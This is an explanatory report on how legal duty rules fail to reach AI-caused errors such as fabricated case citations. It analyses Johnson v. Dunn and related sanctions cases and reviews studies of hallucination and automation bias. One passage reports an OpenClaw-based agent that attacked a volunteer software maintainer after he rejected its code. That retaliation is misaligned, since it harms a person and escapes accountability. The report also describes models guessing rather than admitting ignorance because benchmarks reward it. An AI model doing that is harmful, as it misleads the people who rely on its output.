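# Gaps where professional and procedural duty rules fail to reach errors made with AI

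## How a duty rule works and the ways it can miss an AI error

Professional duties are legal obligations of care and honesty in certain kinds of work, such as law, medicine, finance and engineering. Procedural rules govern how people conduct a formal process such as a court case. Together they determine who must take care, when, and what happens if they do not. When a lawyer files a brief citing a court decision that an AI system invented, or a doctor acts on a wrong AI reading of a scan, a judge, a licensing board or an injured patient normally uses these rules to hold someone to account, but some errors made with AI fall outside them.

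In this report, a *duty rule* is a written rule or settled legal standard that requires a person to act with care or honesty and sets a consequence for failing to do so. A *gap* is a case of harm or misconduct to which no duty rule clearly applies.

Several kinds of organization make and enforce duty rules. In the United States, the American Bar Association, the main national association of lawyers, publishes Model Rules of Professional Conduct. States adopt their own versions, which their disciplinary bodies enforce. The Supreme Court issues the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which trial judges apply. State boards license doctors and engineers and can revoke their licences, and financial regulators write rules for the firms they supervise. Clients and patients can also bring civil lawsuits seeking compensation from a professional who fell below the *standard of care*, the level of skill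 and care that the law expects of a competent professional in the circumstances.

These rules overlap. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues, 2026) discusses those that apply to an American lawyer who files an AI-drafted brief. The Model Rules require competence, diligence, candour towards the court and supervision of staff, a federal rule governs signed filings, and the client can sue for malpractice. An error that one rule misses does not by itself show a gap, because another rule may well cover it.

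### Rules, standards and general powers

Some duty rules specify nearly everything in advance, and others leave the details for later. *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (2024) illustrates the difference with two driving laws. A ban on driving above 25 miles per hour is a rule, while a ban on driving at excessive speed in bad weather is a standard, because its meaning depends on the circumstances. The standard of care is also a standard in this sense, so nobody can say exactly what it requires until a court has looked at the facts.

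*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) compares the costs of rules and standards. Rules usually cost more to create. Standards cost more to use, because people must work out what they require before acting and a court must do so again afterwards. People are also more likely to follow a rule if they can find out what it requires at little expense. With AI, the drafter of a specific rule must foresee how people will use a tool that changes every few months. A standard needs no redrafting, since a court can ask what a careful radiologist would have done with the software's output, but the radiologist may not learn the answer until the lawsuit.

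A *general power* is broader still, a loosely worded authority, such as a ban on unfair business practices, that an official can use where no specific rule applies. Courts have their own general power, called *inherent power*, which is an unwritten authority to control their proceedings and discipline those who appear before them. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a US judge used it to punish lawyers for fake citations that no written rule clearly covered. US courts usually require *bad faith* for such punishment, meaning dishonest or abusive intent, or conduct so extreme that a court treats it as equivalent.

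### The five elements of a duty rule

A duty rule has five parts: when it applies, whom it binds, what fault it requires, what conduct it demands and what remedy it gives. This list is a tool made for this report to find gaps, not a legal doctrine.

Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure has all five. The occasion is the filing of a signed paper in a federal civil case. The rule binds the lawyer who signs, or a *self-represented litigant*, a person who conducts a case without a lawyer. Carelessness is enough for fault. The required conduct is a reasonable inquiry into the law and the facts before signing. The remedy is a *sanction*, a penalty the court imposes for misconduct in the case. A rule can miss an AI error at any of these points, as five invented cases show.

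Suppose a court requires lawyers to verify every citation in a written brief. At a hearing, a lawyer answers a judge's question by reading out a citation from a chatbot on her phone, but the cited decision does not exist. She has filed no brief, so the duty to verify never arose.

A duty rule can also miss an AI error because it covers only certain people. A medical board, for example, can discipline any physician in its state. But a software company's chatbot on a clinic's website might tell a patient to double a dose without any physician seeing the exchange, and the board has no authority over the software company.

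A duty rule can miss an AI error when it requires a certain kind of fault, such as knowledge. For example, a financial adviser bound by a rule against knowingly giving clients false figures might forward an AI-written summary that contains an invented rate of return. If he believes the figure, he hasn't broken the rule.

Sometimes a person does everything a duty rule requires and still lets an AI error through. Suppose a regulator requires banks to have an officer read each loan-refusal letter before it is sent. The officer reads two hundred fluent AI-drafted letters in a day and misses that one gives a reason found nowhere in the applicant's file. The officer has still complied, because the rule doesn't require checking letters against the files.

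Lastly, a rule's remedy may not cover the harm an AI error causes. An arbitration tribunal may strike out an unreliable expert report but has no other penalty. Suppose an engineer submits a report full of studies that an AI system made up, then withdraws it as soon as the other side objects. The tribunal then has no report to strike out, even though the other side has already spent weeks looking for the studies.

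### Why AI exposes gaps

A *fabricated citation* is a reference to a court decision, or a quotation from one, that does not exist; when an AI system invents it, courts call it a hallucination. The systems in question are mostly large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, which learn statistical patterns from a huge body of text and generate new text from them. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, explain why this produces falsehoods even when the training text contains none. They compare generating a valid statement with the easier task of sorting statements into valid and invalid. A model's rate of false output, they prove, is at least roughly twice the rate at which the same model would missort statements:

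rate of false output ≳ 2 × rate of missorting

Models make few spelling errors because spelling follows patterns, which make it easy to sort correct spellings from incorrect ones, but a stranger's birthday follows no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model that has completed only this first stage of training should invent at least 20% of birthdays. The volume and page number of an obscure court decision are a similar kind of fact.

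Later training could teach a model to answer "I don't know". But most tests developers use to compare models give a point for a right answer and nothing for admitting ignorance, so a model that guesses outscores one that abstains. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, measured this kind of guessing on legal material. He took multiple-choice questions about what a cited case had decided, removed the right answer from 1,670 of them and added the option "none of these". Six generative models still chose a wrong answer in 38% to 86% of those questions. Most of the six were inexpensive models, and they ran on low reasoning settings, so the figures may overstate the problem for the strongest systems.

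Newer models have not always fabricated fewer citations. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave 92 legal drafting prompts to eight generations of ChatGPT models. Early GPT-3.5 models fabricated about 25% of citations, the best GPT-4o release of mid-2024 fabricated 1.23%, and GPT-5.1, from late 2025, fabricated 6.57%. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked models to supply a missing medical reference and found that 35.3% of responses from models released in 2026 were fabrications. They tested the models without web search, and access to it might have lowered the rate.

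Duty rules already allow for human mistakes, so an error rate alone would not be much of a problem for them. But a rule that demands "review" assumes that the reviewer will notice what is wrong, and false AI output closely resembles true output, and the person who relies on it did not write it. When the models that Topaz and colleagues tested did name a real paper, they often gave the right first author and invented the co-authors. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, estimate that scientific papers in four large collections picked up 146,932 non-existent references in 2025, mostly a few at a time among genuine ones. Reviewers missed most of the suspect references in a sample of biology preprints, and 85.3% were still there in the published journal version.

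The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines *automation bias* as the tendency to rely too much on automated output and to discount information that contradicts it. Expertise protects against this bias only partly. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises, 27 radiologists read mammograms, some with a deliberately wrong AI suggestion attached. Wrong suggestions cut the share of correct ratings from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists, and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones.

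*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, suggests a milder bias. Experts abandoned a correct judgment for wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments, about 7%. But the 560 include assessments where the AI advice was right, so the figure does not measure how often wrong advice prevailed. The pathologists had also recorded their own estimate before they saw the advice. The size of the bias seems to depend on the task, the interface and whether the user expects to answer for the result.

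With AI, a lawyer can also make a false statement without lying. Before language models, a lawyer who cited a non-existent case had usually made it up or copied it from someone who had, so a rule against dishonesty suited the offence. Model Rule 3.3, the lawyers' candour rule, forbids *knowingly* making a false statement of fact or law to a court. As Restrepo and colleagues read the rules, a lawyer who files a fabricated citation without noticing has failed in competence and diligence. He breaches the candour rule only if he learns the truth, or has strong warning of it, and presses the citation anyway. The lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), the New York case that first made the problem famous, did this when they kept vouching for six invented decisions that the court had already questioned.

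Professional rules bind members of the profession, and a software vendor is rarely one. American courts have no settled doctrine on a vendor's liability for defective AI legal research. No one can discipline the software either. In *No One to Blame*, Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) point out that an AI system cannot stand trial or go to prison, and argue that in some arrangements accountability is unachievable however hard people try. They cite an agent built on the open-source program OpenClaw, which attacked a volunteer software maintainer after he rejected its code. Nobody could identify the person running the agent.

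They acknowledge that "unachievable" is true only while the arrangement stays as it is. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) note in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* that maritime law faced a similar problem long ago. Shipowners were often far away and hard to sue, so courts gained the power to arrest the ship and sell it to pay the judgment. A legislature could give courts a comparable power over an AI agent's funds.

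### Gaps, weak enforcement and the "responsibility gap"

Many AI errors go unpunished even though a rule covers them. Rule 11, for example, covers a fabricated citation in a signed federal brief whether or not anyone notices it. Liu and colleagues observe that when the filer does not check the brief, the work passes to opponents, law clerks and judges, who are badly placed to do it. Their best checking system, built on GPT-5, caught 84.4% of the errors they had planted but raised so many false alarms that its combined accuracy score was 55.0%. Better checking would reduce this enforcement problem, but a lawyer who reads a fake citation aloud would still escape a rule that covers only written briefs. Reaching that error requires a new rule or a general power.

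Philosophers use a similar phrase for a different problem. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control, meaning that they know the relevant facts and can choose freely. Machines that keep learning after they leave the factory undermine that condition. Matthias imagines an adaptive lift that leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so she misses a meeting and a lot of money is lost. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings in response to traffic in the building, and Matthias concludes that nobody can justly be blamed.

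Matthias treats moral and legal responsibility together, but a professional error can involve one without the other. A lawyer who files an invented case could have looked it up, so blame is easy to place even where no written rule covers the filing. Conversely, some laws make a company pay for harm even when it was not at fault. Matthias considers having a human expert verify each result and assume responsibility for it. He rejects this idea for his example of an automated cancer test only because the test was meant for places with no expert, whereas law firms and hospitals usually have one.

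Having a human involved creates the opposite danger, that the person will take the blame for a system's failure despite having had limited control over it. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) named this problem after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. In 1979, operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant shut off pumps that would have cooled the reactor. Early news coverage attributed the accident to human error, although the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling-water level and managers had ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe.

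Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, disputes that responsibility gaps exist and argues that AI produces too many responsible people. In his view, a person must answer for a harm if they helped to cause it and had an obligation to guard against that kind of harm, even if they did nothing wrong. His example is a lorry driver who, through bad luck, runs over a child. The driver is not to blame, but he owes the parents an explanation. By the same test, the engineers, testers, regulators and users behind an AI accident all have to answer for it, and the practical problem is dealing with so many of them. This only partly answers Matthias, since a duty to explain is much less than blame, and a person can fulfil it without compensating the victim.

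A duty rule based on a signature singles out one person from the crowd Kiener describes, so it carries the risk that Elish identifies. How unfair that is depends on what the person could have done to prevent the error. A lawyer can look up a citation before filing it, but the safety driver in the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, one of Elish's cases, had to monitor a machine that was doing the driving and take over in an emergency.

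## Johnson v. Dunn and the fake citations that no rule covered

*Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), decided by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama, concerned two motions that each carried four lawyers' names. One of those lawyers had taken citations from ChatGPT, and none of them had looked those citations up. Frankie Johnson, a prisoner, was suing Jefferson Dunn, the former head of Alabama's prison system, and the law firm Butler Snow was defending Dunn. According to *When AI Policies Fail*, by the retired judge Artigliere (2025), the firm has more than 400 lawyers, and the state had paid it more than $40 million since 2020.

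Both motions concerned *discovery*, the stage of a US lawsuit in which each side obtains evidence from the other. On 7 May 2025 the firm asked for permission to take Johnson's deposition, which is questioning under oath before trial. Both sides agreed the deposition should happen and disagreed only about when. On 12 May the firm asked the judge to make Johnson answer written questions and hand over documents. The first motion contained four false citations and the second one.

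| Case cited | What the motion used it for | What exists |
|---|---|---|
| *United States v. Baker* (2013) | Broad rights to discovery | A real *Baker* decision, at a different page, about a criminal sentence |
| *Kelley v. City of Birmingham* (2021) | A court refused to delay a deposition over unrelated discovery issues | A 1939 decision about a traffic offence |
| *Greer v. Warden* (2020) | A court rejected a prisoner's request to delay a deposition | Nothing |
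| *Wilson v. Jackson* (2006) | A court found no good reason to delay a prisoner's deposition | Nothing; the database number leads to a maritime injury case |
| *Williams v. Asplundh Tree Expert Co.* (2006) | Courts disregard general objections to discovery requests | A case of that name, but no such ruling in it |

Johnson's lawyers reported the false citations on 15 May and suggested that AI had produced them. The judge, Anna Manasco, searched for the cases but could not find them, and the next day she ordered the opposing lawyers and their firm to explain why she should not punish them. They admitted the error on 19 May. In its response, the firm explained that a partner had used ChatGPT to find support for what he thought was a well-established legal position, according to ABA Journal's *AI-hallucinated cases end up in more court filings*.

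That partner was Matthew Reeves. William Cranford, who worked under him, had drafted both motions and sent them for his review. Reeves added the ChatGPT citations without checking them and sent the drafts back. Cranford corrected grammar and typing errors in the new passages, then signed and filed the motions. He told the judge that he did not normally check citations his supervisors had added.

William Lunsford, the partner who led the practice group, did not read the first motion. He skimmed the second and approved it within about fifteen minutes. He explained that in his group, the lawyer who added a legal authority was responsible for its accuracy, so he would not have expected Cranford to check a senior colleague's additions. The motions also carried the names of Daniel Chism, an associate who had received the drafts by email but had not worked on them, and Lynette Potter, whose name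 Cranford had added by mistake.

Butler Snow had warned its lawyers about invented AI output in June 2023. Its policy required them to get written permission from a practice group leader before using a language model for research, and then to check the results fully by traditional methods. Reeves admitted that he knew of the restriction and had not complied. But the firm had no policy on whose names could go under a filing, and its general counsel conceded that it needed to make clear to junior lawyers that they must verify what they sign, even when a senior lawyer sends it to them.

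### The search for a rule

The US Supreme Court has said that judges should ordinarily rely on written rules, where those are adequate, before turning to their inherent power. Manasco therefore considered each rule she had cited in her order to the lawyers.

Manasco began with Rule 11, and wrote that Cranford's conduct would have been "a textbook Rule 11 violation" if these had not been discovery motions. But since 1993, Rule 11(d) has excluded discovery papers, including motions. The committee that drafted the exclusion explained that Rules 26(g) and 37, which deal specifically with discovery, should govern those papers instead. Manasco found nothing in Rules 26 and 37 that allowed her to punish false statements of law in a discovery motion, and concluded that the drafters had probably left this gap by accident. Cranford was a lawyer who had signed a paper without a reasonable inquiry, so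 the only one of the five elements of a duty rule that failed was the occasion. Butler Snow seems to have missed the exclusion, since its briefs accepted that she could punish its lawyers under Rule 11.

Alabama's Rule of Professional Conduct 3.3, the state's version of the candour rule, failed because, like the model version, it covers only falsehoods told "knowingly". The Model Rules define that word as actual knowledge, which a court may infer from the circumstances. Reeves had not checked whether the cases existed, and Cranford and Lunsford did not know that he had used AI. An official comment to the rule does require a lawyer to know that a statement is true, or to believe so after a reasonably diligent inquiry, but only for assertions from the lawyer's own knowledge, such as those in an affidavit. Manasco thought it unclear whether Rule 3.3 applied, and since Alabama's Supreme Court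 had not considered the question, she declined to extend the rule beyond its plain terms.

Local Rule 83.1(f) allows the federal court in northern Alabama to discipline lawyers who breach its local rules, the Alabama professional rules or the Model Rules. Manasco read it as a way to enforce those other rules, with no requirements or prohibitions of its own.

That left the court's inherent power, which the judge held must fill such gaps. She reasoned that no rule expressly forbade what the lawyers had done, but that the rules together make clear that false statements to a court are serious misconduct. Nobody in the case had argued that lawyers may repeat unverified AI falsehoods in discovery motions. This reasonably answers a complaint of unfair surprise, since all three lawyers knew they were not supposed to cite nonexistent cases.

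Sanctions under a court's inherent power normally require worse fault than sanctions under Rule 11, but the difference was smaller here because Manasco had started the proceedings herself. When a judge starts Rule 11 proceedings, the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Alabama, requires conduct "akin to contempt". Manasco did not read that phrase as requiring actual bad faith.

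### What the judge decided about each lawyer

Under Eleventh Circuit law, simple recklessness does not amount to bad faith. Manasco found that all three lawyers' conduct was worse than simple recklessness and equivalent to bad faith.

Reeves was the easiest case. Courts, colleagues and his firm, in its policy, had warned him that AI invents citations, yet he twice added its citations to filings without checking any of them. The judge called this "recklessness in the extreme".

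The judge thought Cranford had ignored the most basic duty of a lawyer who signs a motion. Even a spot check would have shown that the citations were fake, and he did not do one on either occasion. She distinguished his conduct from typing errors and arguable readings of real cases, which she would not treat as reckless.

Lunsford had neither used AI nor filed the motions, but his name was on both. He was also the only one of the three whom the state had appointed as a deputy attorney general, and that appointment allowed the team to represent Dunn. He had not verified the citations or asked anyone else to do so, and he did not usually require it. Manasco also relied on his conduct after her order accusing the lawyers of fabrication. He asked to be excused from the hearing about three hours after the order, and later admitted that he had not investigated the problem first.

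The findings against Cranford and Lunsford come close to treating ordinary carelessness as bad faith. Both men followed their group's usual practice, and neither knew where the citations had come from. Lunsford's attempt to avoid the hearing is some evidence of his attitude, but it came after both motions were filed. Manasco could reply that checking five citations takes minutes, and that the practice itself was the problem because it let a motion reach her without any lawyer having verified it.

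She released Potter and Chism because nothing in the record contradicted their statements that they had not worked on the motions. She also released the firm, Butler Snow, which had tried to prevent the misconduct and had responded seriously. It had hired another firm, Morgan Lewis, whose team of 28 lawyers checked more than 2,400 citations in 330 filings and found no other fabrications.

The gap in Rule 11 probably helped Butler Snow. Under that rule, a law firm must share responsibility for a partner's violation except in exceptional circumstances, as Butler Snow acknowledged in its response. Acting under the court's inherent power instead, Manasco considered only whether the firm itself had acted in bad faith.

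### The sanction and the case against it

Manasco publicly reprimanded the three lawyers and disqualified them from the case. She ordered them to give a copy of her order within ten days to every lawyer in their firm, and to the client, opposing lawyers and judge in each of their pending cases, and then certify that they had. She directed the court clerk to submit the order for publication in the *Federal Supplement*, a series of printed court decisions, and to send it to the Alabama State Bar and any other authority that had licensed the lawyers. They had 24 hours to list their licensing authorities. She paused the case for thirty days so that Dunn's new lawyers could prepare.

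She imposed no fine and did not suspend the lawyers from practice in her district, partly because the Morgan Lewis review had found no wider problem. She also did not order them to pay for the time Johnson's side had spent exposing the fakes, although she listed that cost among the harms. Dunn, who had known nothing about the citations, received no penalty.

In earlier cases, judges had mostly fined lawyers between $500 and $5,000 for AI fabrications. Manasco thought such penalties were too light for such serious misconduct, and argued that if fines and embarrassment worked, "there would not be so many cases to cite." This argument is weak on its own, because nobody knows how many cases there would have been without the fines. Her better reason was that public embarrassment has little effect when the client does not mind, and at the hearing a representative of Alabama's attorney general said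 that Lunsford remained the office's "counsel of choice."

The firm asked for a modest sanction on itself, citing its remedial work and the heavy publicity. It also pointed out that the corrected motions cited real cases for the same legal propositions, so the original motions had stated the law correctly. Manasco called that "a stroke of pure luck". She reasoned that a lighter sanction for that reason would encourage lawyers who already feel sure of their conclusion to use AI without verifying its output, as Reeves had done with ChatGPT.

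A more difficult objection is that all three men received the same penalty. Reeves had asked the judge not to punish his colleagues for his error, and the firm had asked for sanctions that matched each lawyer's role. In *Wadsworth v. Walmart* (2025), another case she cited, the fines ranged from $1,000 to $3,000, and those sanctioned included lawyers who had not seen the AI-assisted motions before filing. Cranford, who had followed his supervisors' practice, was removed from the case and had to send the order to every client with a pending case.

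Artigliere supports the sanctions and praises the judge for separating individual failures from those of the firm, but he warns that such severe penalties could discourage lawyers from using AI responsibly. Disqualification can also hurt a client who has done nothing wrong. Manasco found no hardship because the attorney general's office had lawyers ready to take over, but a client with little money might struggle to replace a legal team in thirty days.

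There appear to be no public reports that the three lawyers appealed or that the Alabama State Bar disciplined them, although bar investigations are usually confidential in their early stages. The bar has issued a formal opinion on AI that, according to Law360's *Ala. State Bar Sets Guidance For Atty AI Use, Billing*, encourages lawyers to use the technology and warns them to be open with clients about it so as not to inflate their bills.

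The Eleventh Circuit may soon consider one of the decisions Manasco relied on. She cited *Boe v. Marshall* (2025), in which another Alabama federal judge punished lawyers for trying to steer a case to a judge they preferred, to justify basing the sanction mainly on deterrence. Maher (2026) reports in *Attys Rip Judge-Shopping Sanctions As Bid To 'Rewrite' Rules* that two Alabama lawyers asked the Eleventh Circuit in January 2026 to overturn sanctions for alleged judge-shopping, apparently the ones imposed in *Boe*. A ruling in their favour could weaken Manasco's reasoning on deterrence.

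Other courts have since used some of the same penalties. *A Pox On Everyone's House* (Embry, 2026) reports that a Mississippi court disqualified all four lawyers in a case involving AI fabrications. In July 2026, the Eleventh Circuit referred a lawyer for possible discipline in *Parnell v. Florida Department of Corrections* (2026). He had failed to explain how several defective quotations and citations got into his brief, according to Law360's *11th Circ. Refers Atty For Discipline Over Suspected AI Entries*.

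### Whether another rule applied

Manasco dismissed Rules 26 and 37 in a single sentence, and her order does not discuss several other possible sources of authority.

Rule 26(g) resembles Rule 11. A lawyer who signs a discovery request, response or objection certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that existing law or a serious argument for changing it supports the paper. If the certification is false without substantial justification, the judge must impose a sanction. The rule's text does not mention motions, but the 1993 committee's note does where it describes what Rules 26(g) and 37 cover together, so another judge might treat a motion for permission to take a deposition as a kind of discovery request. Manasco's reading is more natural, because lawyers normally use "discovery request" for a demand addressed to the other side, and a committee's note cannot add a word to the rule.

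Under Rule 37, the side that loses a motion to compel discovery must usually pay the winner's expenses, unless its position was substantially justified or an award would be unjust. This could apply only to the second of Butler Snow's motions. It also depends on who wins, and a motion with a fake citation can still deserve to succeed. Since the legal point in Butler Snow's motion was correct, the rule might even have favoured Dunn.

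A federal statute, 28 U.S.C. § 1927, fits better. It allows a judge to make a lawyer personally pay the extra costs of "unreasonably and vexatiously" multiplying the proceedings. The fake citations led to two orders, a hearing and several rounds of written explanation. The Eleventh Circuit applies the statute only to conduct tantamount to bad faith, and Manasco made that finding. She could probably have used the statute to compensate Johnson's side, but its remedy falls short because it would not have allowed her to reprimand or disqualify anyone.

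The professional rules on competence and supervision are the strongest reason to doubt that the gap exists. Artigliere argues that existing rules already covered the lawyers' conduct. Rule 1.1 requires the thoroughness and preparation that a competent lawyer would bring to the work, and a lawyer can breach it without knowing that anything is false. Rule 5.1 requires supervising lawyers to make reasonable efforts to ensure that those under them follow the professional rules, which Lunsford failed to do. Artigliere is less convincing on Rule 3.3, which he reads as requiring lawyers to confirm every authority, even though the rule includes the word "knowingly".

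Local Rule 83.1(f) lets Manasco's court punish a breach of either rule. The penalties it lists include reprimand and removal from a case, which were the main parts of her sanction. In her order, she considers the local rule only in connection with Rule 3.3.

One possible reply is that the duty of competence is owed to the client, and Dunn's legal arguments turned out to be correct. Another is that the lawyers had notice of a possible breach of Rule 3.3 but not of Rules 1.1 or 5.1, and it would have been unfair to punish them on a charge they had no chance to answer. But the judge could have cured the lack of notice with another order, as she had already done when she added the second motion to the proceedings. Rule 11 had a gap, but the professional rules may well have covered it.

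### The same judge with Rule 11 available

Manasco faced AI fabrications again in *Rivera v. Triad Properties Corporation*, in an order from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama dated 31 March 2026. This time the false citations appeared in a brief opposing a motion to dismiss the lawsuit. Rule 11 applied because the brief was not a discovery paper.

Joshua Watkins, who represented a businessman and a supermarket company in a dispute over a property deal, filed the brief just after midnight on 3 May 2025. He attributed a Florida decision to a Utah court and quoted words that do not appear in the case he cited. A few hours later he emailed the judge a supposedly corrected version that still contained the Utah error. A forensic analyst later found that Watkins had instructed ChatGPT to check case law against Justia, a free legal website, before using it.

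Over the following months, Watkins denied using AI improperly and blamed court staff for not replacing his brief. He also claimed to have kept his clients informed, but the businessman's daughter swore that he had not told them about the fake citations, and Manasco believed her. Rule 11 covered the brief but not much of the later deception, so Manasco relied on both Rule 11 and the court's inherent power. She suspended Watkins from practice in her district for three months, which she acknowledged was novel for AI misuse, and referred him to the licensing authorities.

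She treated his firm, Burrill Watkins, very differently from Butler Snow. The firm argued that Watkins had hidden the problem from his partners. Manasco answered that if ignorance excused a firm, partners would have a reason not to find out what their colleagues were doing. She reprimanded and disqualified Watkins and the firm, ordered the firm to pay one group of defendants $11,453 in legal fees, and made Watkins and the firm jointly liable for another $35,603.90.

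The fee award in *Rivera* did not fit neatly within Rule 11. When a judge raises a violation on her own, any payment she orders under the rule must go to the court. To recover legal fees, the other side must file a motion, normally after giving the offender 21 days to withdraw or correct the paper. In *Rivera*, Judge Manasco had acted first, and the defendants filed their motions only after a hearing. She accepted the motions because Watkins had had ample warning and time to correct the brief, but acknowledged that events had not followed the order the rule sets out.

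The gap in Rule 11 partly explains the two firms' different outcomes. In *Rivera* the firm had to show exceptional circumstances to avoid sharing responsibility, but Butler Snow never had to meet that test because its lawyers' false citations were in discovery motions. Butler Snow also had written policies, while Manasco found that Burrill Watkins had paid for ChatGPT and encouraged its lawyers to use it without meaningful controls, so she might have treated Butler Snow more leniently even under Rule 11.

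## The inherent power of courts and its limits

Judge Manasco sanctioned the three Butler Snow lawyers under the court's inherent power, which does not come from legislation. In 1812 the US Supreme Court derived this power from the nature of courts, reasoning that a court needs certain powers to exercise any others. A judge who could not silence a disruptive witness or exclude a dishonest lawyer would struggle to finish a trial.

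Inherent power does not come from a drafted rule, so it has little of the detail of a duty rule. Courts can use it against any abuse of the litigation process by lawyers or parties, with remedies ranging from a reprimand to dismissal of the lawsuit. The Supreme Court has set the limits of this power case by case, mainly by requiring fair procedure, a serious level of fault and a sanction that fits the misconduct.

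### How a court uses the power

Either side can ask for sanctions, or the judge can act alone. The misconduct doesn't have to happen in the judge's own courtroom. *Inherent Federal Court Sanctions for Extraterritorial Civil Litigation Conduct* (Parness, 2026) examines *Keyes Law Firm v. Napoli* (2024), in which one law firm sued several others in a Maryland federal court over legal fees they had not shared. The defendants' side then brought two lawsuits in New York to stop the Maryland case. The Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Maryland, held that the Maryland court could impose sanctions for the New York lawsuits even though they broke no specific order. The sanctions, which also covered discovery abuse in Maryland, totaled $1,050,872.

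The judge must then tell the accused what they may have done wrong and let them answer. In *In re Ruffalo* (1968), the Supreme Court reversed a lawyer's disbarment because the disciplinary board had added a charge halfway through his hearing. In her first order, Judge Manasco of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama listed the rules and powers she was considering and gave the lawyers from Friday lunchtime to Monday afternoon to reply in writing. She held a hearing that Wednesday. An appeals court can do all this in writing. In *Parnell v. Florida Department of Corrections* (2026), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit ordered an extra round of briefs so the lawyer could explain where his false citations had come from.

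A court must also find fault before it can use its inherent power to make lawyers pay the other side's legal fees. *Roadway Express v. Piper* (1980) began as a discrimination lawsuit against a trucking company. The employees' lawyers ignored discovery requests and missed a hearing, so the trial judge dismissed the case and ordered them to pay the company's legal fees. The Supreme Court agreed that inherent power could support such an order, but sent the case back because the judge had not found that the lawyers' conduct "constituted or was tantamount to bad faith". Under the *American Rule*, each side in a US case normally pays its own lawyers, and bad faith is one of the few exceptions.

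Appeals courts review a judge's choice of sanction only for abuse of discretion. Newsom (2025), in *McNair v. Johnson*, gives four ways a judge can abuse that discretion: applying the wrong law, following the wrong procedure, relying on clearly mistaken facts, or making a clear error of judgment. An appeals court may therefore uphold a sanction it would not have chosen. It has more freedom to correct a judge who used the wrong test for bad faith, because that is an error of law.

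### *Chambers v. NASCO* and its dissents

The leading case on inherent power began in 1983, when G. Russell Chambers agreed to sell his Louisiana television station to a company called NASCO for $18 million and then changed his mind. NASCO warned him on a Friday that it would go to court on Monday to protect the sale. Over the weekend he and his lawyer transferred the station's property to a trust run by Chambers's sister, hoping to put it out of the court's reach. He and his lawyers then filed groundless motions and delayed the case at every stage. The trial judge eventually made Chambers pay all of NASCO's legal costs, nearly $1 million.

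Rule 11 applied to false papers but not to the weekend transfer, and 28 U.S.C. § 1927, the statute on needlessly multiplying proceedings, applied to Chambers's lawyers but not to Chambers himself. In *Chambers v. NASCO* (1991), the Supreme Court upheld the whole award by five votes to four. It said judges should ordinarily rely on written rules but may use inherent power if they reasonably decide that the rules are not "up to the task". As Parness explains, when only some of the misconduct breaks a rule, a judge can punish all of it under inherent power, which avoids a second round of litigation about the sanctions.

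This test gives judges more freedom than Manasco needed, because rules covered part of the misconduct in *Chambers* and she had found none that covered the misconduct in her case.

The two dissents reasoned differently. Justice Scalia accepted that courts can punish misconduct in litigation, and thought they did not always need to find bad faith. He reasoned that the power exists because courts cannot function without it, and that a lawyer who carelessly misses a trial disrupts the court as much as one who stays away on purpose. He dissented because he thought the award also punished Chambers for breaking the contract, which was not an offence against the court.

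Justice Kennedy, joined by Chief Justice Rehnquist and Justice Souter, objected to letting judges pass over rules that applied. Congress and the rule-makers had attached conditions to those rules, which a judge could now avoid by invoking inherent power. Kennedy thought judges should use the written rules first and inherent power only for conduct those rules did not cover. Manasco broadly followed that order, although Kennedy would probably have expected her to discuss § 1927 as well.

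Kennedy's argument still matters when a gap may be deliberate. Federal appeals courts disagree about whether § 1927 applies to law firms or only to individual lawyers. Parness asks whether a court that reads the statute to exclude firms would defy Congress by sanctioning a firm under inherent power. Manasco avoided this problem by concluding that the drafters of Rule 11 had accidentally left discovery motions uncovered.

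A recent petition to the Supreme Court made a related argument, relying on a 1958 decision holding that a court's authority to dismiss a case for discovery failures comes from Rule 37, not inherent power, according to Fed Circuit Blog's *ThermoLife International LLC v. BPI Sports, LLC*. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case. If the argument were right and extended beyond dismissal, it would threaten sanctions like Manasco's, since her case also arose in discovery.

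### Limits on the sanction

*Goodyear v. Haeger* (2017) limits fee awards under a court's inherent power to costs that the other side would not have had without the misconduct. The Haeger family blamed a Goodyear tyre for a crash in their motorhome and settled their lawsuit, then learned that the company had withheld test results about the tyre. The trial judge ordered Goodyear and its lawyers to pay $2.7 million for the family's legal fees from the first dishonest discovery answer onwards. Constitutional Law Reporter's *SCOTUS Clarifies District Court's Ability to Sanction Bad-Faith Conduct* reports that the Supreme Court unanimously found this award beyond the judge's authority.

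Suppose a lawyer files a brief citing cases that an AI system invented, and the opponent spends thirty hours answering it, including four hours searching for those cases. At $400 an hour, the answer costs $12,000, but the judge can award only $1,600 for the search, plus the cost of seeking sanctions. In *Parnell*, the court awarded fees only for the time spent on the motion to strike the false passages and sanction the lawyer. This limit is fair to the offender, but it also means the offender pays very little for a fabrication that the opponent spots quickly.

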